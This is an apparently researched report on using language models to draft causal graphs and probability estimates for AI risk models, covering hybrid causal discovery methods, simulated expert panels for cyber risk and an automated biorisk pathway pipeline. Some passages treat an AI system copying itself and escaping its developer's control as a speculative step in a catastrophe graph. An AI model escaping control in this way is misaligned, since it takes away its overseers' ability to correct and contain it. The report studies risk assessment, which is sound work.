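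These results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the causal-parrots claim, because a model that can only recite causal facts could not solve new puzzles about letters. But in the puzzles, the model is told every relevant correlation and that no variable is missing. An analyst who asks for a graph of a cyberattack provides neither, so the model has to supply the facts as well as reason from them.

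### What frontier models can do in 2026

The strongest models do well when they have data. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents carry out causal data analysis, GPT-6 had a 96% pass rate on one track, while the next three models had 73 to 79%.

Language models do worse on open-ended questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to trace the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. All six were far from perfect, but they did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine what happens next. GPT-5.5 ranked first and Claude Opus 4.7 second, both for the coherence of their causal chains and for their coverage of the relevant outcomes.

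Drawing a causal graph from general knowledge is more like the second task than the first. None of these studies had a frontier model from late 2026 reproduce an expert graph published after its training, which would be the most useful test for risk analysts. The evidence suggests that current models can reason about causes when they have the facts and room to work through them. They probably still rely heavily on association when answering a short question about a familiar subject.

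### Subjects with arguments instead of outcomes

None of these studies tested a graph of AI catastrophe, so what follows is an inference from other subjects. Texts about smoking mostly agree with the evidence because researchers have followed many smokers and recorded what happened to them. In OLMo's and BLOOM's training data, correct causal statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones, so association is a fairly good guide to ordinary causes.

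There is no such record of AI systems causing a catastrophe. People have written arguments, forecasts, scenarios and fiction about it, and how often a claim appears in these texts reflects how much it interests writers, not how often it has come true. A language model relying on association would tend to include the pathways that people discuss most and omit the ones that few have considered. One that reasons well would depend less on popular stories but would still take many of its premises from the same texts. Human experts also lack outcomes to learn from, which is a reason to distrust any confident causal graph of AI catastrophe, whether a person or a language model drew it.

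The problem is worse for some arrows than for others. Criminals have sent fraudulent emails and stolen data for decades, so a model can draw on many real cases for the step from break-in to harm. It has much less evidence for a step in which an AI system escapes its developer's control. An analyst should therefore judge the evidence for each arrow separately. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence for the speculative steps, because the models were probably trained on many of the same arguments.

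An analyst can use two of the tests above to check a doubtful arrow. Suppose a draft has an arrow from "the AI system can copy itself" to "the AI system escapes control". The analyst can describe the system in neutral terms, as a program that can copy its files to other machines, and see whether the language model still draws the arrow. The analyst can then add a fact that should break the link, such as that the program's computer is not connected to any other. If the language model still draws the arrow, it is probably repeating a familiar story.

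## Correcting a drafted graph with data and outside checks

Rewording a question can reveal that a language model is repeating a familiar story, but only evidence from outside the model can show whether an arrow in its graph is right. If an analyst has records of the variables, a causal discovery algorithm can supply some of that evidence. Combining a drafted graph with data usually improves the graph. But most methods for doing this need data that AI risk analysts don't have, and a badly chosen method can make a good draft worse.

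### Where the draft enters the algorithm

The PC algorithm, whose steps helped language models with the Corr2Cause puzzles, can also be run on recorded data. It starts with every pair of variables linked, tests each pair for independence, first overall and then with one or more neighbouring variables held fixed, and removes the link if any test finds independence. In the phishing graph, capability → break-in → harm ← defence, capability and harm are associated overall but not among attempts that led to a break-in, so the algorithm removes the link between them. Break-in and defence are unrelated until harm is held fixed, so both must point to harm. The algorithm cannot determine from the data whether capability points to break-in or break-in to capability.

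An analyst can use a draft as a starting graph, which the algorithm then extends or edits. The draft can also serve as a prior, which makes the drafted arrows more likely but lets strong data outweigh them. Or the analyst can use the draft only to decide which tests the algorithm runs first.

A starting graph is dangerous if the algorithm is not allowed to change it. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that translates easily to cyberattacks. Suppose that an attacker's skill improves their emails, their malware and their ability to hide, and that these three do not affect one another. The draft wrongly leaves skill unconnected to the other three variables, and the analyst forbids the algorithm from adding the missing links. Comparing attackers of equal skill would show that the other three are not directly linked. But the PC algorithm holds fixed only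 the neighbours of the variables it is testing, and skill has no neighbours, so the algorithm never makes that comparison. It ends up with three false links and none of the three true ones, however much data it has.

In Guess2Graph, only a statistical test can remove a link. The algorithm first tests the links that are absent from the draft. If those links are false, removing them early leaves each variable with fewer neighbours, so there are fewer later tests that could remove a true link by chance. If the draft is wrong, the only effect is that the tests run in a worse order.

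Hiremath and colleagues prove that with unlimited data this method finds the right links however bad the draft is. The proof assumes that the true graph has no loops, that the data include every common cause, that no two influences cancel out exactly, and that the tests become reliable as data accumulate. With limited data, a redesigned version of the algorithm is guaranteed to be at least as likely to find every link as it would be with random guesses in place of the draft, if the draft is right about at least half of the links. This guarantee also assumes that the drafter's errors are independent and equally common for true and false links. Language models probably violate both conditions, since their false arrows cluster on indirect links.

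The second guarantee compares the redesigned algorithm only with itself. In simulations, the algorithm beat the other versions when the guesses were at least 70% accurate. With guesses from Claude Opus 4.1 and 100 records of 11 proteins, it scored about 10 percentage points above the baselines. The protein graph is a well-known benchmark, though, so Claude may have remembered it.

Guiding the tests is the safest of the three uses of the draft, but it uses only the language model's judgment of which links exist and not its judgment of their direction, which is usually much better.

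### Gains on simulated data, and a harder case

Srivastava and colleagues combined GPT-4's breadth-first drafts with the PC algorithm. They did not let the algorithm remove a drafted arrow, even when a test found independence. Their headline result is an F1 of 0.67 on the Alzheimer's graph, compared with 0.54 for the language model alone. The full results vary with the type of data and test, from 0.60 to 0.73 for the combination. These are the F1 scores for one of the settings:

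| Graph | Language model | PC algorithm | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

On the respiratory graph, recall rose from 0.45 to 0.80 while precision fell from 0.90 to 0.64. Requiring the graph to include the drafted arrows worked there because nearly all of them were correct. Forbidding arrows that the language model had left out lowered F1 on both graphs where Srivastava and colleagues tried it, which is unsurprising since GPT-4 had missed more than half of the true arrows. When experts supplied the forbidden arrows for the bus graph, F1 rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.70.

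Kitson and Constantinou combined the algorithms' results with the language models' answers, giving each equal weight. For each pair of variables, they averaged the two sources' support for an arrow in each direction, an undirected link and no link, then built a graph from the best-supported arrows. The combined graph had a higher F1 than the better of the two sources on 22 of 26 networks, and the average gain across all 26 was 0.056. Much of the gain came from correcting the direction of arrows. The algorithms had favoured the wrong direction, or had no clear preference, for 312 true arrows, and adding the language models' answers corrected 210 of them.

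Both studies simulated their data from the reference graph, so the data agreed with the experts' graph and contained no hidden common causes. Real records were less helpful when Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus*, ran 20 algorithms on data from 1,808 patients at an Irish hospital. They compared the results with a graph that GPT-4 had drafted and two clinicians had corrected. The best F1 score was 0.16, and two algorithms found none of the arrows in the corrected graph.

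That does not show which side was wrong. Some variables were missing for more than 70% of patients. Every patient also had gestational diabetes, which is a collider for its own risk factors, so selecting only these patients can create false associations between those factors. An analyst working from a database of reported AI incidents would have the same selection problem.

### Refinement that removes true arrows

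Data can also make a draft worse. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (Komarasamy, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods for improving drafts from GPT-5.2. Local refinement adds, deletes or reverses one arrow at a time to improve a score that rewards fit to the data and penalizes complexity. The paper's own method, CLARA, asks the language model for several graphs, scores them on the data, shows the model the best ones as examples and asks for more. After five rounds, it merges the seven best graphs, keeping every arrow that appears in any of them unless it would create a loop.

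They tested both methods on simulated records from the Alarm network and on real records of 3,856 first pregnancies, for which they had an expert graph of 13 variables and 31 arrows. Lower figures are better:

| | Single draft | Local refinement | CLARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, SID | 205.7 | 194.2 | 139.8 |
| Alarm, SHD | 48.2 | 41.6 | 66.0 |
| Pregnancy, SID | 8.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Pregnancy, SHD | 29.2 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

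On the pregnancy data, local refinement deleted true arrows and raised the number of wrong answers about interventions by 138%, even though the graph's SHD improved. The outcomes were fairly rare (3.8% of the women developed gestational diabetes), and weak influences on a rare outcome may improve the fit too little to outweigh the penalty. With Llama-3.3-70B, whose drafts were worse, the increase was only 8%.

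CLARA's SID on Alarm was 32% lower than the single draft's, but its graph was further from the reference by SHD, and its precision fell from 0.4 to 0.3. SID does not penalise extra arrows as such, which favours a method that merges many drafts. In the pregnancy graph, CLARA found all 31 expert arrows and added 30 more, for a total of 61. A graph of 13 variables can have at most 78 arrows without a loop. The researchers had already ruled out arrows that ran backwards in time.

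It is also unclear how much the data contributed. CLARA's SID on Alarm hardly changed when the researchers replaced 60% of the recorded values at random instead of 20%. In a separate test, merging seven graphs instead of three reduced the SID from 185 to 154, while running more than five rounds made almost no difference. Merging the same number of drafts without any data might have done nearly as well, but the study did not test this.

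A clinician rated 26 of the 30 extra arrows as established and the other four as plausible. The clinician was apparently the same expert who had left them out of the reference graph. Either that graph was quite incomplete or people find an arrow more convincing once someone has drawn it, as with the reviewers in *InsightFlow*.

### Asking the model only about disagreements

Two other methods keep the arrows on which the sources agree and focus on the ones in dispute. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, LLM-CR. GPT-4o and a standard algorithm each produce a graph. LLM-CR then scores every disputed arrow on how much it improves the fit to the data (a weight of 0.40), how much remaining dependence it explains (0.25), and how consistently GPT-4o supports it (0.35). It accepts arrows whose total score is positive, provided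 they don't create a loop.

LLM-CR had the highest F1 score on four of five graphs, including 0.88 on a nine-variable Alzheimer's graph, where the best alternative scored 0.73. On the fifth graph, about how people walk, the algorithm alone scored 0.79 and LLM-CR scored 0.68. GPT-4o alone scored 0.26 on that graph, so giving its answers the usual weight probably lowered LLM-CR's score.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, estimate how far to trust the language model before using it. Three algorithms vote on every pair of variables. The researchers treat unanimous results as correct, test the language model on 30 of them, and estimate each algorithm's accuracy from its agreement with the others. If L is the language model's accuracy and A that of the algorithms, the language model's share of the vote on a disputed pair is:

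(L − 0.5)³ / ((L − 0.5)³ + (A − 0.5)³)

If the language model's accuracy is 0.7 and the data-based method's is 0.8, the language model gets 0.008 / 0.035, or 23%, of the vote. A model no better than chance gets none. Peng and colleagues calculate separate shares for whether a link exists and for its direction. On a 76-variable network, their graph had a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 28, compared with 69 for the next-best method that used a language model. The method's weak point is its assumption that the language model is as accurate on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, since the disputed pairs are probably harder.

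Neither method re-examines an arrow that the sources agree on. If a hidden common cause makes two variables move together, the algorithm may link them because of that correlation, and the language model may link them because people often mention them together.

### Should a language model decide any arrow?

A 2025 position paper, *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argues against all these uses except guiding the search. It holds that a language model should not help determine whether an arrow exists or which way it points, even by supplying a prior that data can outweigh.

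One of its arguments is that language models predict each word from the words before it, whereas a causal graph predicts each variable from its causes. This shows that the training task is not causal inference, but a trained model may still be able to reason about causes. The models that solved most of the Corr2Cause puzzles in 2026 are evidence that it can.

Many hybrid methods score a graph by adding a term for the language model's opinion to a term for how well the graph fits the data. The paper also objects that these terms are on different scales, because the data term grows with the number of records and the other does not. But Bayes' theorem combines the logarithms of a prior probability and a likelihood in the same way, and a prior should matter less as data accumulate. The objection is stronger when the model's figures are not real probabilities, and Kumar and colleagues found that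 models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

The paper also suggests that researchers may inflate their results by putting the answers into their prompts. It tested GPT-4 on 14 small networks, using both carefully edited descriptions and rougher text from sources such as Wikipedia. With the rougher text, most of the wrong priors remained in the final graph. Published gains may therefore be overstated, including those of Kitson and Constantinou, whose variable descriptions came from a model that had seen the reference graphs.

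The disagreement matters most for arrows whose direction the data cannot determine. If two graphs fit any possible data equally well, even a weak prior decides between them, and more records will never correct it. An analyst who doesn't use a language model still has to choose a graph. Zahoor and colleagues picked one of the possible graphs at random when an algorithm left some directions open. A language model that gets most directions right is better than that, provided the analyst marks which arrows came from the model and has an expert check them.

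The position paper's method does not fully follow the paper's own rule. The language model suggests starting graphs and changes, and a statistical score is used to choose among the results. Before the search begins, however, the method drops pairs of variables that the language model rates as very unlikely to be linked, which comes close to deciding that those arrows do not exist. *CausalGuard* (2026) is stricter and uses the language model's probabilities only to propose candidate graphs. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) falls between the two. It treats the language model's statements as claims that can be withdrawn and shows where they conflict with the data.

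### Votes and second opinions

Without data, an analyst can still ask the same model several times, ask other models, or have a second model review the draft. LLM-CR does some of this before using the data. It prompts GPT-4o ten times about each possible arrow and requires at least seven answers to agree. GPT-4o then checks the result against rules, such as which kinds of variable can cause which, and keeps an arrow only if it can give a mechanism specific to that pair.

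These checks catch answers that change from run to run, arrows that break an explicit rule, and arrows that the model can't give a specific reason for. They are much less likely to catch a mistake that the reviewer would also make. For example, a reviewer can easily describe how smoking causes respiratory disease, so they might approve a direct arrow between the two when the path should go through lung damage.

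Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. *Step-by-Step Causality* (2026), which combines several language models, assumes that their errors are approximately independent. If five models each wrongly accept 30% of absent arrows, and their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the rate to 16%. But if the same misleading claims in their training data lead all five to accept the same 20% of absent arrows, and each independently accepts 12.5% of the rest, the vote reduces the rate only from 30% to 21%. Adding more models with the same shared errors cannot bring it below 20%. At that rate, about 18 of the 91 absent arrows on the Alzheimer's graph would be wrongly accepted however many models voted.

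These figures are invented, and the true overlap between models' errors is unknown. But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so we can't safely assume their errors are independent. Adding a reviewer with different information helps more. Zahoor and colleagues first checked GPT-4's arrows against published studies, then had the two clinicians review them separately before meeting to agree on a graph. The arrows they removed included one from having had a large baby to diabetes, because they doubted its direction and were concerned about confounding. Diabetes in an earlier pregnancy can lead to a large baby.

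### Testing links when there are no outcomes

Nobody has records of AI-enabled catastrophes from which an algorithm could learn a graph. But an analyst can test some of the arrows separately and check whether the graph fits observations from less serious cases.

An uplift trial tests a single arrow by randomly giving some participants access to an AI model and comparing their performance on a task with that of participants without access. For the arrow from capability to break-in, the participants could be security testers attacking a practice network. Because access is random, the testers' skill cannot confound the result. If 40% of 50 attempts succeed with the AI model and 10% of 50 succeed without it, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 46.

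A trial can also test whether a missing arrow belongs in the graph, such as one from capability directly to harm. Researchers could start every participant inside the network and see whether those with the AI model steal more data.

Testers in a trial on a practice network may not behave like criminals facing real defenders. For dangerous tasks, researchers have to substitute harmless ones, which adds another uncertain step between the trial and the real harm. Rare successes are also hard to measure. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 would require nearly 8,000 attempts in each group.

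Ordinary incident records can test other parts of the graph, because every missing arrow implies that two variables are unrelated, at least once certain others are held fixed. The phishing graph has three missing arrows, and so three implications:

- Attackers with the AI model do not face systematically stronger or weaker defences.
- The strength of a company's defence against intruders already inside does not affect how often attackers get in.
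- Among break-ins, harm is equally common with and without the AI model.

If 70% of break-ins that used the AI model led to harm and only 40% of the others did, the graph would probably be missing an arrow or a common cause. This comparison requires records of harmless break-ins, many of which companies may never notice. Passing all three tests would not prove the graph right, because the same pattern would appear if the arrow between capability and break-in pointed the other way. The trial would have to test that arrow's direction.

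A draft with many arrows is harder to test in this way. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no such implications, so no pattern of incidents could count against it. Merging many drafts may therefore lower the risk of missing an arrow but make the graph harder to refute. For some steps, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, there may be no relevant incidents and no safe way to run a realistic trial, so only argument would support the arrow.

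## Supplying the probabilities

Once an analyst has decided which arrows to draw, each node needs numbers. AI risk modellers already use language models to estimate them. In the cyber risk models published by the non-profit SaferAI, experts simulated by language models supplied most of the estimates of AI's effects. Simulated experts have given probabilities close to those of human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers have sometimes differed widely from human estimates. Even close agreement on the numbers would not show that a language model could have chosen the steps in the causal model.

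### SaferAI's cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's methodology to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It takes the steps in each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting initial access or moving from one machine to another. It leaves out a tactic if failing at it would not clearly stop the attack.

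The baseline figures, for attackers without AI help, were based on crime statistics and case studies, and an expert reviewed each model. An AI system's capability was measured by the hardest task it could solve on one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for reporting them. These tasks sometimes correspond only loosely to the steps of an attack. Phishing, for example, depends on social engineering, which neither benchmark tests.

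The simulated experts were five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a prompt describing a different kind of security specialist. In the prompt, the researchers gave the baseline value and took the model through the skills needed for the benchmark task, then asked for a best guess and a range. They used only one round because a second had made little difference in early experiments.

They then fitted a distribution to each answer. Probabilities got a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Quantities got a PERT distribution, whose mean depends on the ends of its range, a and b, and its most likely value, m:

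mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

To simulate the yearly loss, a program repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together.

The formula helps explain the odd result that the AI systems of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios. One reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The other was that the experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline is 5 to 45 attackers and most likely 10, which gives a mean of 15. A simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 11 but gives a range of only 8 to 14, which gives a mean of 11. The expected number of attackers has fallen by 27% even though the best guess has risen by 10%, purely because the range is too narrow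 at the top.

### Human and simulated experts compared

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for a human version of the exercise, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. Each expert had to make up to 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability.

The human answers were an imperfect benchmark. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

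On probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human experts on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, their estimates were up to 70% lower. The estimated increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Such a large gap can come from modest differences, because the model multiplies its factors. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each half as high, the total is an eighth as high. If six step probabilities are also 6% lower, it falls to about a twelfth:

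0.5³ × 0.94⁶ ≈ 0.086

The simulated experts also varied less than the human experts did, and sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system. These lower estimates make little sense, because the prompt stated that the more capable system could also do all the easier tasks. The human experts' distributions, but not the simulated experts', developed longer tails as the AI system became more capable, as one would expect of guesses about something nobody has seen.

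For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect come from simulated experts alone, and one cybersecurity expert checked them for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated experts more thoroughly. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI paper, so the two studies are not fully independent. In the *Scalable Delphi* protocol, a language model plays every role in a Delphi process, including the mediator who summarises the estimates and arguments between rounds without attributing them. Each panel has five simulated experts with different backgrounds, and the final answer is the average of their revised estimates.

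The researchers first tested the method on questions with known answers. They took published tables of AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.87 to 0.95 for panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

The panels also used added evidence. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, and above 0.85 when they gave both with descriptions. On BountyBench, it was already about 0.82 without names, because the table shows that agents are much better at patching vulnerabilities than at detecting them. Using only the average score for each type of task gave 0.79, so much of the high correlation on BountyBench required no knowledge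 of the agents.

The improvement on Cybench could have come from memory, since that benchmark is older than both models and a model needs the names to recall a score. Memorisation would also explain the weak results without names, which the first version of the paper treated as evidence against it. A later version has better evidence against memorisation. When the researchers asked for the scores without showing the rest of the table, the average error was 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the full exercise. The panels were also nearly as accurate on agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended.

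Lorenz and Fritz then compared the panels with human experts. In an earlier study, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed at developing malware with AI systems of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human Panel A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed by 16.6. This doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was accurate, because it must have differed from Panel B by at least 11.6 points, and nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Opus 4.1 differed from Panel A by 12.8 points. Its estimates were generally higher than Panel A's, while Panel B's were lower.

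The later version also repeats SaferAI's ransomware exercise. With GPT-5.1 it took about 11 minutes and cost $11. The probabilities were again close to the human ones, but the quantities were not. These are the median estimates for attackers with the most capable AI system, with the product of each column added as a rough guide to the number of attacks:

| | Baseline without AI | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
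|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

Opus 4.1's figures imply about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. Both panels named the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so a reviewer could not have predicted the gap from the reasons they gave. An analyst can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to give lower quantities than the human experts in SaferAI's own test, whereas Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones.

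The choice of language model affected the estimates more than the choice of persona. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. The discussion had made each panel look more certain without bringing the two models much closer together. An analyst who wants to know how uncertain an estimate is should therefore compare several models' estimates before any discussion, as Lorenz and Fritz also recommend.

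Such a discussion can pull a minority view toward the majority, as happened with a question about ransoms. The worksheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the average over all victims, about $165,000, which was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question. The fifth expert on the Opus panel read it as the humans had and first answered $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after learning that the others were far lower. When the researchers reworded the question, every expert started within 6% of $550,000. They had found the ambiguity by comparing the panels' answers with the humans' and reading the models' reasoning. Without a human panel, the low figures might have gone into the risk model.

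### What these tests cannot show

Lorenz and Fritz could check the benchmark estimates because somebody had run each agent and recorded its score. Nobody has comparable records of how often criminals succeed with a given AI system. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that the shortage of data on harm from AI makes risk models hard to validate. A good estimator can also interpolate a hidden benchmark score from the scores of similar agents, but an analyst estimating the chance of a new kind of attack has no such set of figures to work from.

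Agreement with human experts is weaker evidence than a correct answer, because the experts may be wrong too. A language model can also match the experts without making a good estimate of its own. In SaferAI's exercise, both received the same baseline figures, so a model that merely repeated them would have come close to the experts' estimates wherever the experts expected AI to change little. Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can conclusively prove an estimator reliable. They present accuracy on known quantities and sensitivity to evidence as conditions that any reliable estimator must meet, but an estimator that meets both may still be unreliable about harm.

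### Ranges, priors and effect sizes

Researchers have tested language models' estimates more directly in subjects with good data, and found the models overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning did not reliably help.

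Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the answers and measured each error as a multiple of the width of the model's range. If 95% of these errors are smaller than three widths, for example, every remaining range should extend three widths on either side of the estimate. But this requires similar questions with known answers, which an analyst modelling AI-enabled attacks doesn't have. The analyst can infer that the ranges are probably too narrow, but not by how much.

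A rough estimate can still be useful as a prior that is then updated with data. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, were among the first to ask language models for priors directly, and they compared some of these priors with those of six psychologists. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, found that priors from models up to o4-mini were worth about as much as five observations. Such priors add very little when data are plentiful but help considerably when there are none.

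Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, tested the task closest to a risk modeller's. They gave 2024 models the structure of 80 published Bayesian networks and asked for the probability tables. The answers were better than random or uniform tables, and better still in combination with data. To combine them, the researchers treated the model's probability q as if it came from α earlier observations. With c successes in n real trials, the estimate is:

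p = (αq + c) / (α + n)

Suppose a language model puts the chance of a break-in at 40%, the analyst gives that estimate the weight of 10 observations, and 10 of 50 attempts in a trial succeed. The combined estimate is (4 + 10) / 60, or 23%. With 500 attempts and the same success rate, it would be 20.4%, so a poor prior does little harm once there are enough attempts.

Effect sizes have proved harder. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gave four models seven causal graphs and asked how much each variable would change with its causes. The three larger models, including GPT-5.4, gave different answers over 25 identical runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The researchers then added a false arrow to a graph about consumer spending, putting it in a different place in each of four tests. On the paper's main measure of error, Gemini 2.5 Flash and both Llama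 models became less accurate in all four tests, while GPT-5.4 became more accurate, with its error falling from 1.96 to 0.90 in one case. A false arrow should not improve accuracy, so this result suggests that the numbers a model supplies for the true arrows can depend on which other arrows are in the graph.

### Good numbers in the wrong structure

In all these exercises, the language model filled in a structure it was given. SaferAI's researchers chose the attackers, targets and steps, and decided which benchmark to use for each factor. Lorenz and Fritz say their method is meant to estimate specified quantities from supplied evidence. A model that does this well has shown that it can answer well-posed questions, but the simulated experts never attempted the separate task of deciding which questions to ask.

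The list matters because accurate answers can still give a wrong total. Suppose an attack has two steps and attackers complete each of them 50% of the time. Multiplying gives 25%. But if half of the attackers are skilled and complete each step 90% of the time, while the rest manage 10%, the true figure is 41%, because the same people tend to succeed at both. The total can also be too low when the steps are independent. If attackers have a second route that works 20% of the time and that the model omits, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8, or 40%, rather than 25%.

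Asking better questions can fix the first error. Murray and colleagues ask for the probability of each step given success at the previous one. In the example, 82% of attackers who complete the first step also complete the second, so the probability of completing both is 0.5 × 0.82, the correct 41%. This works only if the estimator remembers that the attackers who complete the first step are mostly the skilled ones. No question about the listed steps can fix the second error.

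Murray and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's models have gaps of this kind. The models do not include multiple attack paths, and they assume that defenders do not respond to attackers' use of AI. The simulated experts could not have corrected either gap by estimating the individual factors.

An analyst can look for such gaps by asking some experts to estimate the total probability before they see the steps. If their answers are far from the product of the step probabilities, the structure may be missing something. The check is rough, since each expert may have a different attack in mind, but it at least lets an expert account for a route that the modeller forgot.

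## Drafting hazard analyses and risk pathways

In SaferAI's exercise, people chose the steps of each attack and language models supplied the numbers. Other researchers have asked a language model to draft the steps as well. The drafts are long and plausible, but engineers who check them often find many errors. The drafts seem to be better when people have already described the system in detail.

### A biorisk graph from one policy report

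*Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) describes a pipeline in which language models build almost the whole risk model. Marx made it in a weekend for a hackathon, presents it as a proof of concept, and advises against basing decisions on its results.

The pipeline starts from a single document, the 2024 *National Blueprint for Biodefense* by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the report and wrote out causal chains. Each has one source, one to five intermediate steps and one harmful outcome. This is the main line of one of them:

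protective equipment runs out → staff unprotected → staff infected → hospital short of staff → patients die

Different chains often describe the same step in different words, so the pipeline then tries to merge duplicates. It finds the two labels closest in meaning and prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, to write a label that covers both. In a separate call, the same model scores the proposed merge from 0 to 10. The pipeline accepts the merge if the score is at least 8 and the merge would not create a loop.

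Gemini also acts as a simulated expert. It estimates how likely each step is once any of its causes has occurred, and how much damage each outcome would do in dollars. The pipeline runs 1,000 simulations with these figures and ranks the nodes in three ways:

- Betweenness is the share of the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a node. It depends only on the graph's shape.
- Birnbaum importance is the expected harm when the node is active minus the expected harm when it is not.
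- The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is how much expected harm would fall if a decision-maker learned the true value of the node's parameter before choosing what to do.

To see how EVPPI works, suppose one policy leaves an expected harm of $60 million. A second leaves $40 million if contact tracing works well and $100 million if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Without more information the first policy is better, because the second averages $70 million. Someone who knew how well contact tracing worked would choose the second policy only when it worked well, which would lower the expected harm to $50 million. The information is therefore worth $10 million.

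The top-ranked node is an undetected first case by betweenness, declining vaccine effectiveness by Birnbaum importance, and an unmitigated first wave by EVPPI.

Marx interprets Birnbaum importance as the harm that an intervention could prevent by switching a node off. But the formula as written compares cases where the node is active with cases where it isn't, and these may differ in other ways. In the chain above, infection among staff is a confounder because it can cause a staff shortage and also spread to patients. The formula would therefore attribute some deaths from the spread of infection to the shortage, even though hiring temporary staff would not prevent them.

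### What Marx tested

Marx tested the merge checker on 50 pairs of labels that meant the same thing and 50 that did not. It accepted 74% of the valid merges and 16% of the invalid ones. With so few pairs, the true rates could plausibly be 60 to 84% and 8 to 29%, respectively. A wrong merge can do a lot of damage because it connects everything that leads to either step with everything that follows from either, creating pathways that no chain contained.

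The pipeline made about 1,500 attempts to merge nodes but removed fewer than 30 of roughly 285. Marx concludes that the threshold was too strict. The final graph still has separate nodes for "Animal-to-human pathogen spillover" and "Human pathogen spillover".

The test did not check whether the chains are right. Marx is not a biorisk expert and could not judge their quality, and no expert reviewed them. Claude Code extracted them in an interactive session that nobody can replay exactly, so it is unclear how much a second run would differ. A report by virologists would probably have produced a different graph. The *Blueprint* calls for government reforms, and many of the graph's sources are government shortcomings, such as the lack of a national public health data system.

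### Pathways lost to refusals

The prompts for extracting chains and estimating numbers repeatedly triggered the models' safety filters. Marx warns that the pipeline may underrepresent risks that the models refuse to discuss. This is worse than a random omission because a filter is most likely to block the most dangerous subjects, so the missing pathways may be among the most serious.

The results do not show how much was lost to refusals. In the ranking of outcomes by expected harm, economic losses in the pork industry come eighth and deaths from AI-related biological incidents come 28th. That order could be correct, or it could reflect refusals or how much space the *Blueprint* gives each subject. An analyst using such a pipeline should at least record every refusal as a gap in the graph, so that an expert with suitable access can decide what belongs there.

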